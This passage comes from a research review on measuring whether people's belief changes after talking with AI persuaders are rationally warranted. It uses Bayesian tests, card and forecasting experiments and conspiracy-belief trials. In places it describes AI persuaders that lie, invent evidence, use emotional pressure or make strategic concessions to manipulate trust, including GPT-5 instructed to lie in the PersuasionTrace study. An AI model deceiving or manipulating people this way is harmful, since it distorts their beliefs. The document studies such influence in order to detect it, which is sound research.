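A participant starts at 50%, goes to 80% after the AI's first message and returns to 50% after its second. Each change is 0.3, so her movement is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Her uncertainty is 0.25 at both the start and the end, a reduction of zero. Movement with no reduction in uncertainty looks like unwarranted updating.

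She could still be a perfect Bayesian. If each message is an independent report that is right 80% of the time, the reports will sometimes contradict each other, and she should then end up where she started. These are all the possibilities:

| The two reports | Chance | Her belief | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | 32% | 50% → 80% → 50%, or 50% → 20% → 50% | 0.180 | 0 | +0.180 |
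| Agree | 68% | 50% → 80% → 94%, or 50% → 20% → 6% | 0.110 | 0.195 | −0.085 |
| Average | | | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0 |

Nearly a third of perfect Bayesians would show the suspicious pattern. But if all of a hundred participants showed it and none became more certain, chance would be a very poor explanation.

A single belief path is strong evidence against Bayesian updating only if its movement is extreme. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07. The participant would have to go to 80% and back twelve times to pass that limit, and in a chat with four messages, each message would have to swing her belief by about 72 points. There is no corresponding lower limit. Someone who moves from 50% to certainty in tiny steps may be reasoning perfectly, as when each day without a gaffe makes a politician's victory slightly more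 likely.

With belief paths from many people, a researcher can subtract each person's uncertainty reduction from their movement and test whether the average difference is zero. Augenblick and Rabin advise against this test unless the total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take about 17 people each going from 50% to 80% and back.

They applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and those who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair roughly passed the test once the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise. The forecasters' excess movement arose without a chatbot trying to persuade them, so excess movement after a conversation with an AI means little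 without a comparison group. The average can also hide opposite errors. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* reports that betting and option prices move too much when news is weak and too little when it is strong.

### Drawing the AI's side at random

Instead of 2π − 1, a researcher can multiply the change in belief by anything the person already knew, and for a Bayesian the product should still average zero. In a persuasion trial, the natural choice is the side the AI argues for, coded as +1 for the claim and −1 against it.

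If a coin flip decides which side the AI argues, its side is not evidence about whether the claim is true. Learning that the AI will argue for the bus lanes should therefore leave the participant at 30%, and the arguments that follow shouldn't move her on average either. Across many claims, her beliefs shouldn't drift towards whichever side the coin picked.

This still allows a participant to learn from an advocate. In the earlier example, a favourable study has an 80% chance of existing if the lanes work and a 20% chance if they don't, and the AI must argue for the lanes but never invents evidence. The participant hears about the study 38% of the time, and should then raise her belief that the lanes work to 63%. The other 62% of the time she hears only slogans, and should lower it to about 10%. Weighted by how often each happens, these average 30%, her starting belief.

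A listener who moves from 30% to 63% when shown the study, but ignores the slogans and stays at 30%, will average 43%. That is a 13-point shift towards the AI's side, although she responded correctly to every piece of evidence she was shown. Her mistake is that she doesn't count a weak case as evidence against the side that made it. A random-side trial would detect this mistake, but a judge who rates only the arguments the AI made could easily miss it.

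The same balance holds when the AI lies, provided the listener knows how often it does. If it invents a study half the time when no study exists, she will hear about a study more often (69% of the time), but hearing about one should change her belief less. Her average belief afterwards is again 30%.

Real participants only partly meet the conditions for this test. They have to know that the AI is an advocate whose side was chosen by a coin flip, and researchers can tell them so. Participants who aren't told may reasonably assume that the AI chose its side because the evidence favored it. The choice is then itself evidence, and some drift is sensible.

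Participants also have to know how good the AI's case usually is for true claims and for false ones. This is harder, because most participants have only one conversation and never learn whether the claim was true. They could learn from repeated rounds with feedback, but the experiment would be longer and less like ordinary use.

People's starting beliefs also have to be accurate on average, so that about 30% of the claims they rate at 30% are true. The conspiracy believers in the experiments by Costello and colleagues were very confident in theories that were mostly false. Good evidence should lower such beliefs, so the average change shouldn't be zero. Assigning the AI's side at random reduces this problem. If people start too high, good evidence lowers their beliefs whichever side the AI takes. This counts as movement away from the AI's side when it argues for the claim and towards it when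 it argues against, and the two cancel if they are about the same size.

If people's expectations about the evidence may be inaccurate, there is hardly any way to test whether their updating was warranted. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) cites a result by the economist Pooya Molavi that when people's model of the evidence may be wrong, any average belief after the evidence is consistent with Bayes' rule as long as it gives no weight to possibilities they had ruled out completely. Someone who starts anywhere between 0% and 100% could therefore drift any distance towards the AI and still have followed Bayes' rule but misjudged the AI. Drift in a random-side trial shows that people reasoned badly, misjudged the AI or misjudged their own knowledge, but not which.

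The absence of drift is weak evidence of good reasoning, since people who ignore the AI completely also show no drift. An AI can also choose what evidence to reveal in order to steer people whose beliefs show no drift, which economists call Bayesian persuasion.

Many existing trials can't supply suitable data for Augenblick and Rabin's test, because the AI argues against whatever the participant believed at the start. Anyone persuaded in such a trial usually moves towards 50%, at least at first, and the test counts that as excess movement. Someone who goes from 80% to 60% has a movement of 0.04 and her uncertainty rises by 0.08, so her excess movement is 0.12. Applying the test to these trials would largely repeat the finding that the AI was persuasive.

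### Why careless answers look like over-reaction

A participant might believe a claim at 50% throughout a conversation but set the slider carelessly, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10 points. Each new report differs from the last by the errors in both, so it adds 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 to her movement on average. Over the nine reports after her first, her average movement is 0.18, the same as for going from 50% to 80% and back. Her uncertainty hasn't fallen, so she looks over-reactive even though her belief never changed.

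Random error with variance σ² adds 2σ² to movement for each change in belief. It also lowers measured uncertainty by σ² at both the start and the end, so it cancels out in the uncertainty reduction.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, which tested language models rather than people. Five models searched sets of real results, such as those for protein variants or reaction conditions, for the best option by repeatedly choosing a batch of experiments and seeing the results. Another model read their reasoning and estimated the probability they gave to each ingredient being in the best option. Those estimates contained errors, much like a participant's slider settings.

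To see how much the errors mattered, the researchers simulated a perfectly rational agent and added noise to its beliefs. Over 300 simulated searches, its excess movement averaged 0.024 per step, close to the 0.025 that the formula predicts. This was clearly different from zero, so the test wrongly classified the agent as irrational.

The noise also distorts a simpler measure, the Martingale Score, which *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) introduced for language models. It is the slope from regressing changes in belief on starting beliefs. A Bayesian's slope is zero. A positive slope means that beliefs move further in the direction they already lean, and a negative one that they move back toward the middle. The rational agent with noisy reports scored −0.035. The bias could be much larger among people. If random error makes up a fifth of the variance in their answers, as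 in the earlier example of regression to the mean, people who never change their minds have a slope of −0.2.

Akke and colleagues used consecutive changes in reported belief to correct the movement test for reporting errors. A report that is too high by mistake makes the change before it too large and the change after it too small, so errors push consecutive changes in opposite directions. For a rational agent, the average product of two consecutive changes is −σ², so multiplying it by −2 gives the 2σ² to subtract. For the slope, they used the report before the starting belief to isolate the part of the starting belief that isn't error. Both corrections brought the simulated agent's scores to about zero.

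The five models still over-reacted to new results after the corrections, and their first update was roughly three times as large as later ones. He and colleagues had found the opposite in models that reasoned at length about forecasts, opinions and paper reviews, with positive slopes in 51 of 54 setups that used step-by-step reasoning. Random error pushes the slope down, so it can't explain that result. The findings may differ because He and colleagues' models were mostly thinking about information they already had, while the five models choosing experiments received new data.

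The corrections would be harder to use on people. They need at least three reports per person, and most persuasion studies collect two. Researchers could instead estimate the noise from a control group that talked about something else, since its members have little reason to change their minds. The corrections also assume that errors in successive reports are unrelated, but people often repeat their last number, including its error. About two-thirds of the reports in Biswas and colleagues' study of AI accuracy repeated the previous number.

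A more serious problem is that the correction treats every reversal as noise. If an emotional appeal really moves a participant from 50% to 80%, and she returns to 50% after calming down, her consecutive changes point in opposite directions, just as they would with noise. The correction would subtract part of the effect the researcher was looking for. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that very large random errors may be better treated as a departure from rationality than as noise to remove.

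### Belief reports after every message

Testing movement properly requires a record of beliefs during the conversation. Moore and colleagues collected their repeated ratings on PersuasionTrace, a platform they built for this. Their 255 completed conversations include 9 controls on unrelated topics, 32 standard debates, 24 spoken ones, and 106 about a decision in the participant's own life, such as whether to leave a stressful job. In the other 84, participants also rated related beliefs. The persuader was OpenAI's GPT-5, instructed to keep its messages short, build rapport and lie if that helped.

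In those 84 conversations, all about whether social media are making people stupid, the researchers sorted the sequences of ratings into two groups. The 44 people in the first group barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to the AI's position, while the 40 in the second ended about 44 points closer. The second group typically made a large move early on and then drifted part of the way back.

An average over everyone would describe neither group, but the sorting method produces as many groups as the researcher requests, and Moore and colleagues requested two. They acknowledge that the groups differ mainly in how much people's beliefs changed, so responses may vary continuously instead of falling into two types. The AI made emotional appeals more often in conversations with the group whose beliefs changed more (p = 0.043). This fits the suspicion that emotion drives large changes, but the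 AI chose its style during the conversation and may have used more emotional appeals with people who were already wavering.

The larger movers would probably fail Augenblick and Rabin's test. A participant who starts at 80%, falls to 30% and recovers to 36% has a movement of 0.25, while her uncertainty rises by 0.07. But the result would be hard to interpret, because the AI always opposed the participant's first answer, 54 of the 84 people started at 65 or higher, and it isn't clear what would make a statement about people becoming stupid true. The generic on-screen instructions also described the other party as "another participant" and didn't mention that it had a position to defend, so anyone who took them literally couldn't have anticipated one-sided argument, although the paper says elsewhere that participants knew they would have a persuasive dialogue with an AI. Moore and colleagues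 have released their data, so other researchers could compute the movement statistic, but a fair test would need a new experiment with factual claims and an AI assigned at random to argue for or against them.

### A Bayesian simulator of ordinary listeners

Moore and colleagues also built a simulated listener, and because it uses Bayes' rule, it could pass for the benchmark that the other tests do without. It runs on their Bayesian networks of related beliefs, for which language models supplied both the beliefs and the probabilities linking them. When the persuader sends a message, another model splits it into separate claims and rates how strongly each supports the persuader's side, from 0 to 1. The simulator converts a supportive rating *p* into a likelihood ratio:

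$$\text{likelihood ratio} = 1 + f\,(2p - 1)$$

The force of the claim, *f*, depends on how relevant the claim is and how well its style suits the simulated listener, who may respond to logic, emotion or authority. A claim with *p* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.5 has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, which raises a belief from 50% to 58%. The network then updates the other beliefs to reflect this change, and a language model writes the listener's reply.

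Moore and colleagues judged the simulator by how closely it resembled people. A language model that read the conversations and belief reports rated it 81 out of 100 for being humanlike, compared with 80 for real participants and about 64 for language models simply told to play a listener. They also started the simulators from real participants' beliefs and compared the results with those of other people who had started with similar beliefs. The differences were small, with an average error of 0.143 for the Bayesian listener and 0.145 for the language models, but Moore and colleagues treat this comparison as only a pilot result.

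The simulator therefore describes how people might update, not how they should. Its likelihood ratios don't measure how much more probable a message would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A frightening story has a larger effect on a simulated listener who responds to emotion, whether or not the AI made the story up. A real participant whose belief changed as much as that listener's would be typical of such people, but the change could still be unwarranted.

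The simulator behaves more sensibly than the alternatives in one respect. When the persuader merely repeated that the statement was true or false, the Bayesian listener moved less than it did in response to GPT-5's arguments, while the language models playing listeners moved more. Moore and colleagues ran this comparison only on simulated listeners, so it doesn't show whether repetition would move real people as little.

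## Does over-updating or ignoring strong evidence show that reasoning was bypassed?

People change their beliefs too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence, even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Both errors might also be signs that an AI has bypassed someone's reasoning, so researchers need to know how large the errors ordinarily are before attributing them to a chatbot.

### What people do with a playing card

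The most exact figures come from *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, by the economists Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler. They showed 500 people the contents of two decks of cards, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. A computer picked a deck at random, so each deck had a starting probability of 50%. It then revealed one card from that deck, and participants estimated the chance that the card had come from each deck. The mix of suits set the likelihood ratio. If spades make up 60% of one deck and 40% of the other, a spade has a ratio of 1.5 in favour of the first deck. The study used 16 signal strengths, with ratios from 1.02 to 20, and decks of 337 or 1,665 cards so that participants couldn't read the answer directly from the screen.

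Almost everyone moved in the right direction, but the size of the move depended too little on the strength of the card. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that this formula fits the average response well:

$$\text{perceived strength} = 0.88 \times (\text{true strength})^{0.76}$$

Strength here is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, ignoring its sign. A Bayesian would have 1 in place of both numbers. Dividing perceived strength by true strength gives the updating coefficient, so the formula predicts how an average person would respond to any ratio in the tested range:

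| Likelihood ratio | Warranted belief, starting from 50% | Average belief the formula predicts | Updating coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 52% | 54% | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 61% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 67% | 66% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 80% | 76% | 0.8 |
| 20 | 95% | 88% | 0.7 |

People switch from over-reacting to under-reacting when a card points to the right deck 64% of the time, a ratio of about 1.8. With the weakest cards, they responded as if the evidence were twice as strong as it was. This over-reaction is small in percentage points, since a coefficient of 1.5 on evidence with a ratio of 1.1 adds only a little over one point. The under-reaction to strong evidence is much larger. If the formula also holds for someone who starts at 30%, the careful bus-lane study should take an average person to about 76%, while Bayes' rule gives 90%.

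This baseline doesn't account for Ann's move from 30% to 70% after the holiday count, since an average person would stop at about 45%. It also doesn't account for Ben's move from 30% to only 40% after the careful study. But people differ widely from the average. The economists gave participants three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those who solved all three put 0.52 less weight on weak cards than those who solved none, and slightly more weight on strong cards. Both errors also shrank with practice over the 12 rounds. A coefficient of 2 on weak evidence could therefore be ordinary for someone new to the task.

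When the two decks had the same mix of suits, a drawn card was no evidence for either deck, and 69 of 72 participants answered exactly 50%. A change in belief after an empty slogan is therefore a stronger sign that reasoning was bypassed than too large a change after weak evidence. However, a slogan is harder to recognise as worthless than a card drawn from one of two identical decks.

The economists' explanation is that people can usually tell which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they shift their estimate towards the strength they would expect from evidence in general. This makes weak evidence seem stronger than it is and strong evidence seem weaker. The explanation involves no failure to reason, because a sensible person who was unsure of the evidence's strength would do the same.

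### Whether the card results carry over to arguments

Everyone in the first experiment started at 50%, so the economists repeated it with priors of 25%, 33% and 50%. People gave their priors slightly too little weight, but the pattern for strong and weak cards remained. Drawing a card is still very different from having a conversation about bus lanes.

They then asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning before and after it scored. The fans were given no numbers and relied on their knowledge of the game, and the economists took their benchmark from an outside statistical estimate. Fans updated too much after a basket that gave a team the lead in the first quarter, when it is weak evidence about the result, and too little after the same basket in the fourth quarter, when it is strong evidence. The shift from over-updating to under-updating came in the third quarter. The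 betting and option prices mentioned earlier, which cover about 260,000 sporting events and some 20 years of the American stock market, also move too much when the outcome is far away and too little near the end.

In all of these settings, people know which way the evidence points, but in conversations they often don't. An argument that a city's bus lanes "changed how people travel", for example, could point either way. When people are unsure of the direction, the economists' model predicts that they stay closer to their original view, and so under-react on the whole. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) found that participants given the same information under-reacted when they judged an underlying state and over-reacted when they forecast an outcome. So people who hear about the holiday count might move too little on "do the lanes work?" and too far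 on "how long will journeys take next year?". *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a model that predicts over-reaction in complex settings with noisy signals, and many arguments fit that description. Researchers therefore can't simply copy the figures 0.88 and 0.76 into a persuasion study.

### Conservatism, and what people overlook in a sample

For decades, psychologists thought that people mostly under-react to evidence, a pattern that Ward Edwards and others found in the 1960s and called conservatism. Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review covers about 500 experimental conditions from 21 papers in which people learned from signals like the cards, and it concludes that under-reaction is by far the more common error. But none of the experiments that showed people a single card or ball used one that was right less than 60% of the time, so researchers had hardly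 looked in the range where Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found over-reaction.

This matters for AI studies because the evidence a chatbot offers in a few sentences may often be weak. A researcher who expects conservatism would treat an updating coefficient of 1.3 as a sign of undue influence, when it could be the normal response to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2.

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found in 1992 that people pay more attention to how striking a sample looks than to how much it should count. Suppose each traveller asked whether journeys have become shorter answers correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others. If four out of five say yes, the three-vote lead gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5³, or about 3.4. If 12 out of 20 say yes, the lead is four votes and the ratio is about 5.1. The second survey is stronger evidence, but the 80% in the first looks more convincing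 than the 60% in the second. A person can make the mistake of changing her belief more after the first survey without any influence from a chatbot, although a chatbot could exploit this tendency by citing the first survey to persuade her.

### Why some people barely move on anything

Someone who ignores strong evidence from an AI may ignore most evidence. Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018), in *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait*, tested 297 students at Aarhus University in Denmark on pattern, word and number puzzles. After each set, students estimated their chance of having scored in the top half of a group of eight. They then saw six coloured balls, one at a time, and gave a new estimate after each. Each ball had a 70% chance of being black for students in the top half and a 30% chance for the rest, so a black ball had a likelihood ratio of 2.3.

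About a quarter of the estimates didn't change, and a tenth moved in the wrong direction. Most of the rest changed too little. Moves in the wrong direction were about twice as common after bad news, which suggests that some were self-serving rather than careless. Students who updated less than average on one set of puzzles tended to do the same on the others. Differences in responsiveness accounted for 21% of the variation in final beliefs among students who had received the same feedback.

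If conservatism is a personal trait, researchers could measure it before the conversation with a short neutral task, such as one using coloured balls, and compare each participant with their own baseline. A participant with a coefficient of 0.3 on both the task and the AI's evidence is updating normally for them. But Buser and colleagues also found that students were more conservative about puzzles that tested skills they considered important in their field of study. The neutral task would therefore predict too much updating on a topic that touches on a participant's identity, such as their politics, and it could look as if the AI had made them resist the facts.

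### Radiologists who underused an AI's predictions

People can respond weakly to an AI's evidence even when the evidence is good and the AI has no agenda. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) paid 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients and estimate the probability of various conditions. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an image classifier's probabilities. The researchers compared all the estimates with the pooled opinion of five highly experienced specialists, since many chest conditions have no definitive test.

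The classifier was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Their estimates shifted towards the predictions, so they didn't ignore them. The predictions improved accuracy when the classifier was confident and reduced it when the classifier was uncertain.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated a version of Grether's regression. The radiologists put a weight of 0.88 on their own opinion and only 0.26 on the classifier's evidence, where a Bayesian would put 1 on each. At a weight of 0.26, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 has the effect of evidence with a ratio of 2.2. The card formula predicts a weight of 0.7 for evidence that strong. In a persuasion study, a weight of 0.26 would look like a sign that flattery or suspicion had made people unresponsive to good reasons, but the radiologists gave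 the evidence this little weight when the AI only displayed a number.

The radiologists' other mistake was to ignore that the classifier's opinion and their own were partly based on the same image. Suppose a condition occurs in 5% of patients and the classifier gives a probability of 30%. By itself, this is fairly strong evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of about 8. But a radiologist who has seen a shadow on the X-ray and already puts the chance at 60% may have reason to lower her estimate, because the classifier's 30% also takes that shadow into account. In about a fifth of the readings, someone who ignored the overlap would move in the opposite direction from a Bayesian. So people can update in the "wrong" direction because they didn't notice that two sources share information.

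The estimated size of the radiologists' neglect depends on what the researchers assume. When Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in which radiologists take the overlap fully into account, the weight on the classifier was 0.53, twice as large. They rejected that model, which fitted the data worse, but few persuasion studies will have the thousands of paired readings that made it possible to choose between the two models.

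### Good reasons for ending up somewhere else

The errors discussed so far are ordinary ones, but a person who has reasoned well can also depart from the benchmark if the researcher has used the wrong benchmark.

Distrust of the source is the simplest case. Suppose Ben thinks that the chatbot would invent a favourable result half of the time when the careful study had none to report. The formula for invented evidence then changes the study's likelihoods from 80% and 4% to 90% and 52%. Their ratio is 1.7, which warrants a move from 30% to 43%. Ben moved to 40%, so his coefficient rises from 0.15, which looked like a refusal to listen, to 0.8.

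Background beliefs can even lead two people to update in opposite directions on the same evidence. Suppose the council publishes a report that praises the bus lanes. An honest council would publish such a report 80% of the time if the lanes worked and 20% of the time if they didn't. A council that cares mainly about its image would do so 40% of the time if the lanes worked, since it would have little to prove, and 80% of the time if they failed, since it would want to hide the failure. Two residents agree on these figures, and both give the lanes a 50% chance of working. One is 90% sure that the council is honest, and the other gives that only a 20% chance.

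For the trusting resident, the report has a probability of 0.76 if the lanes work and 0.26 if they don't, a likelihood ratio of 2.9. For the suspicious one, the probabilities are 0.48 and 0.68, a ratio of 0.7. After reading the same report, the first resident correctly goes up to 75% and the second correctly goes down to 41%.

*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) discusses models in which Bayesians agree about how evidence works and differ only in their background beliefs. A well-known theorem shows that two Bayesians who share an endless stream of evidence will eventually agree about the future, provided that neither has ruled out something the other thinks possible. Freeborn's earlier work shows that this can fail when a person's beliefs about many things depend on one another. More evidence can then bring people's overall beliefs closer together while driving them apart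 on the one question they are arguing about.

One example is the 2018 Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford testified against Brett Kavanaugh, then a nominee to the US Supreme Court. Before the hearing, 42% of Americans in one poll were unsure whom to believe. Within days the share had fallen to 22%, and 73% of Democrats believed Ford while 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. Bayesian models show that such a split could be rational, but polls can't establish whether it was in this case. A researcher who assumed that the testimony had the same likelihood ratio for everyone would have judged one party's updating badly wrong, whatever ratio they chose.

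Background beliefs can also change during a conversation. Suppose a chatbot shows the suspicious resident that independent auditors check the council's reports, and she raises her estimate of its honesty from 20% to 90%. The report now justifies a belief of 75% for her as well. But the researcher asked for her likelihoods before the chat, so that the AI could not influence them, and those imply 41%. If she moves to 75%, her reasonable response will look like a large error in the AI's favour.

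An argument can also change a belief without supplying any new fact. Suppose a participant thinks that 40% of commuters use the bus, that the bus lanes save each of them six minutes, and that the lanes delay each driver by two minutes. Because most people drive, she has always seen the lanes as a loss, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that they have shortened the average journey. The chatbot multiplies her own numbers and shows that bus users save 2.4 minutes per commuter while drivers lose 1.2, so the average journey is 1.2 minutes shorter. If she then moves to 90%, she has reasoned well, but the chatbot gave her no evidence in the benchmark's sense, because everything it told her followed from what she already believed. Bayes' rule applies to people who have already worked out everything their beliefs imply, which no one has done. The same problem arises when an argument raises a possibility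 the participant had never considered, such as the factory closing between the two traffic counts.

### What persuades people on Reddit

Freeborn and colleagues also studied real arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users post an opinion, invite others to dispute it, and award a badge to any reply that changes their mind. They took an existing collection of 3,051 discussions, used language models to sort the replies into ten kinds of strategy, and tested which strategies predicted a badge. Concession was the strongest predictor (a coefficient of +0.86), followed by empathy (+0.39). Challenging the other person's assumptions (−0.37), changing the subject (−0.48) and, more weakly, using logic and evidence (−0.16) were associated with fewer badges. Emotional appeals had no detectable association with badges.

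Warmth persuaded people more than data did, which seems to count against the idea that reasons change minds. In a companion paper with almost the same title, *Change My View* (2026), Freeborn argues for a more generous reading. If people disagree because their background beliefs differ, more data won't help until they share some assumptions about how to read it, and a concession helps establish those assumptions. On this view, concession contributes to reasoning.

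We can't tell from the forum data which reading is right. The strategies weren't randomly assigned, so people may have conceded more readily when the two sides were already close. The badge records only changes that the poster chooses to acknowledge. The coefficients come from a model that combines each strategy with a language model's forecast of the outcome, so they are a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size. But the findings count against the common shortcut of treating any belief change that follows friendliness as suspect.

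### The same evidence as plain text

Despite these exceptions, over-updating on weak evidence and under-updating on strong evidence can still reveal a good deal about an AI. They can do so if the researcher compares people both with Bayes' rule and with other people who received the same evidence without the AI.

For each participant who talks with the chatbot, the researcher lists the chatbot's factual claims and their sources, leaving out compliments, warnings and repetition. Another participant with a similar starting belief then reads the list as plain text. If the researcher randomly assigns participants to chat or read, the two groups will be alike in conservatism, background beliefs and how they misjudge weak evidence. They will also encounter the same new possibilities, as long as the list includes arguments, such as the sum about commuters, as well as facts.

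Suppose that people who start at 30% end at 45% after reading about the holiday count and at 65% after chatting about it. Chatting shifted the log-odds by 0.82 more than reading did, which is as much as a further piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.3 would add. The researcher can calculate this excess without knowing how strong the holiday count is as evidence, because its strength is the same for both groups and cancels out. BASIL uses the same idea when it compares a user's opinion with a stranger's.

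We still need the likelihood ratio to tell whether the excess was an improvement. People under-react to strong evidence, so a chatbot that explains the careful study well might raise readers' 76% to 85%, closer to the warranted 90%. The best design therefore varies both the strength of the evidence and how people receive it, then measures how much the strength affects their beliefs. The table gives final beliefs for people who start at 30%. The plain-text figures come from the card formula, and those for the two chats are invented for illustration.

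| | After the holiday count (ratio 2) | After the careful study (ratio 20) | How many times stronger the careful study seems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian who trusts the source | 46% | 90% | 10 |
| Bayesian who thinks the source invents evidence half the time | 36% | 43% | 1.3 |
| Average reader of plain text | 45% | 76% | 3.9 |
| Chat that explains the evidence clearly | 46% | 85% | 6.7 |
| Chat that relies on pressure | 65% | 80% | 2.2 |

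The last column divides the final odds after the careful study by the final odds after the holiday count. In the chat that relies on pressure, people move a long way whichever study they hear about, so the quality of the evidence has little effect on their final odds. This fits Moti Gorin's account of manipulation. Distrust also makes the two studies have similar effects, but both effects are small. If people move a long way on weak evidence only in the chat, a researcher can rule out conservatism, distrust and most other innocent explanations, which is the best argument for keeping the two warning signs.

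However, plain text isn't a perfectly neutral source. A chatbot answers the participant's own objections, and its answers may not interest the person who reads them later, so some of the extra belief change in the chat group will come from relevance. Researchers could match the two people on their objections as well as their starting beliefs. Conversation also holds attention, and a reader who skims the list will change their beliefs less, so the study should check that both groups remember the claims. Another group could read the same list labelled as written by an AI. Any difference between the labelled and unlabelled lists would come from attitudes to AI, and any difference between the labelled list and the chat would come from the conversation.

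Little existing data allows such comparisons. Kovach and colleagues note that they did not design their photograph experiment to compare AI with other sources, so it cannot show whether a stranger's verdict would have influenced people as much.

### When the comparison clears an AI too easily

A chatbot could exploit people's ordinary errors without producing any excess. Suppose it presents ten independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Their combined ratio is 2.6, which warrants a move from 30% to 53%. A participant who takes them one at a time and over-reacts to each as the card formula predicts ends at 65%. The formula would put her at 50% if she received them as one piece of evidence of the same total strength. Someone who reads the same ten arguments one after another in a list may also end at 65%, which would make the excess zero.

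People may not respond to a stream of arguments this way. In an experiment by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, participants gave three cards shown together less weight than a single card as strong as the three combined, although the three-card rounds always came later, so fatigue or practice may have played a part. But people seem to overvalue weak evidence in general. Participants who could buy cards before guessing often bought ones that were right only 53% or 55% of the time and cost more than they were worth. When the cards were right 73% of the time, 81% of participants bought too few.

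A persuader who knows this would do better to split up the evidence, and El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation includes exploiting people's existing biases. Researchers should therefore report both the distance from the warranted belief and the excess over plain text. In the example, the 12-point gap would show that people ended up too confident, and the zero excess would show that the chatbot's manner wasn't the reason.

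### Bypassed reasoning or misplaced trust

Even if a participant updates clearly more after a chat than after reading plain text, her reasoning may not have been bypassed, because she may think that the chatbot is more reliable than it is. If she assumes that it would have discarded any traffic count distorted by the school holidays, she might give its report a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of 2. That would take her from 30% to 63%, almost as far as the chat that relies on pressure, though her only mistake would be about the chatbot's reliability. Agarwal and colleagues face the same uncertainty about radiologists who updated too little. They say that they can't tell whether the radiologists failed to follow Bayes' rule or followed it with a wrong idea of how the classifier works.

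A speaker can gain trust through a tactic such as conceding a weak point. Suppose a participant thinks that a fair-minded speaker admits a weak point in 60% of conversations and a hired advocate does so in 20%. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of fairness, so if she was undecided, she should now be 75% sure that the speaker is fair. But anyone can instruct a chatbot to admit a harmless weak point in every conversation. She will then trust it more than she should and give all its later evidence too much weight, though each step will follow from what she believes. The chatbot's operator would have caused this over-updating on purpose, but the participant's capacity to reason would have worked throughout.

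Researchers can distinguish misplaced trust from pressure to some extent. Someone who trusts a chatbot too much should over-react to whatever it says, including evidence on unrelated topics and evidence against the claim it argued for earlier. Someone who changed her mind because the chatbot frightened her about bus lanes has no reason to over-react to its views on coffee. If the problem is trust, telling people how accurate the chatbot really is should also remove the over-reaction. This accuracy test needs a chatbot that people believe is more accurate than it is, unlike the AI in the photograph experiment.

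Another test uses participants' own opinions of persuasive tactics. Before the experiment, the researcher asks whether a source that uses guilt trips is more or less likely to be right. Most people would presumably say less likely. The chatbot then presents the same evidence to everyone, but adds a guilt trip for half of the participants. If people who said guilt trips are a bad sign move further toward the chatbot's position when they receive one, trust can't explain it, because by their own account they should trust that chatbot less. This is about as close as belief reports can come to showing that something other than reasoning moved them. The test works only for tactics that people recognise and have an opinion about, so it would mostly miss the hidden kind of influence that Susser and colleagues describe.

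## What do studies of conversations with AI show against this standard?

No study seems to have measured priors, likelihoods and final beliefs together in a free conversation between a person and an AI. Searches of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, found none, but they didn't cover journals or the rest of the web, so one may exist there.

Several studies come close to this standard. Biswas and colleagues calculated how much people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy should have changed, but that AI made no arguments, and Kovach and colleagues' AI gave only verdicts on photographs. The PersuasionTrace experiments tracked beliefs message by message, but their likelihoods came from language models. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) includes every input the benchmark needs, but its respondents were AI models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o estimated the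 chances that a man and a woman were each a doctor, before and after receiving new information. They also estimated how many male and female doctors and nurses perform surgery, and the researchers used these likelihoods to calculate what each model should have concluded. The researchers asked for the likelihoods first in some sessions and last in others, a precaution that would also be useful in studies of people.

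### Conspiracy theories with and without facts

Among the experiments on real persuasion, *Just the Facts* has the most usable priors, because participants rated their confidence that a specific statement was true. Costello and colleagues had reported in 2024 that talking with an AI lowers belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. In the two new experiments in *Just the Facts*, with 2,193 American adults, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which mattered. Everyone in the analysis had described a conspiracy theory and rated their confidence in it at 50 or higher out of 100.

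| What the researchers changed | People | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | | |
| Nothing: the AI argues against the theory with evidence | 333 | 10.9 |
| The AI informs instead of persuading | 127 | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 137 | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Participants think of the chat as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
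| The rated statement leaves out the participant's own evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
| Participants rate their belief before laying out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| The AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | | |
| Nothing: the AI argues against the theory with evidence | 336 | 14.6 |
| The AI sends one tailored message instead of chatting | 364 | 11.8 |
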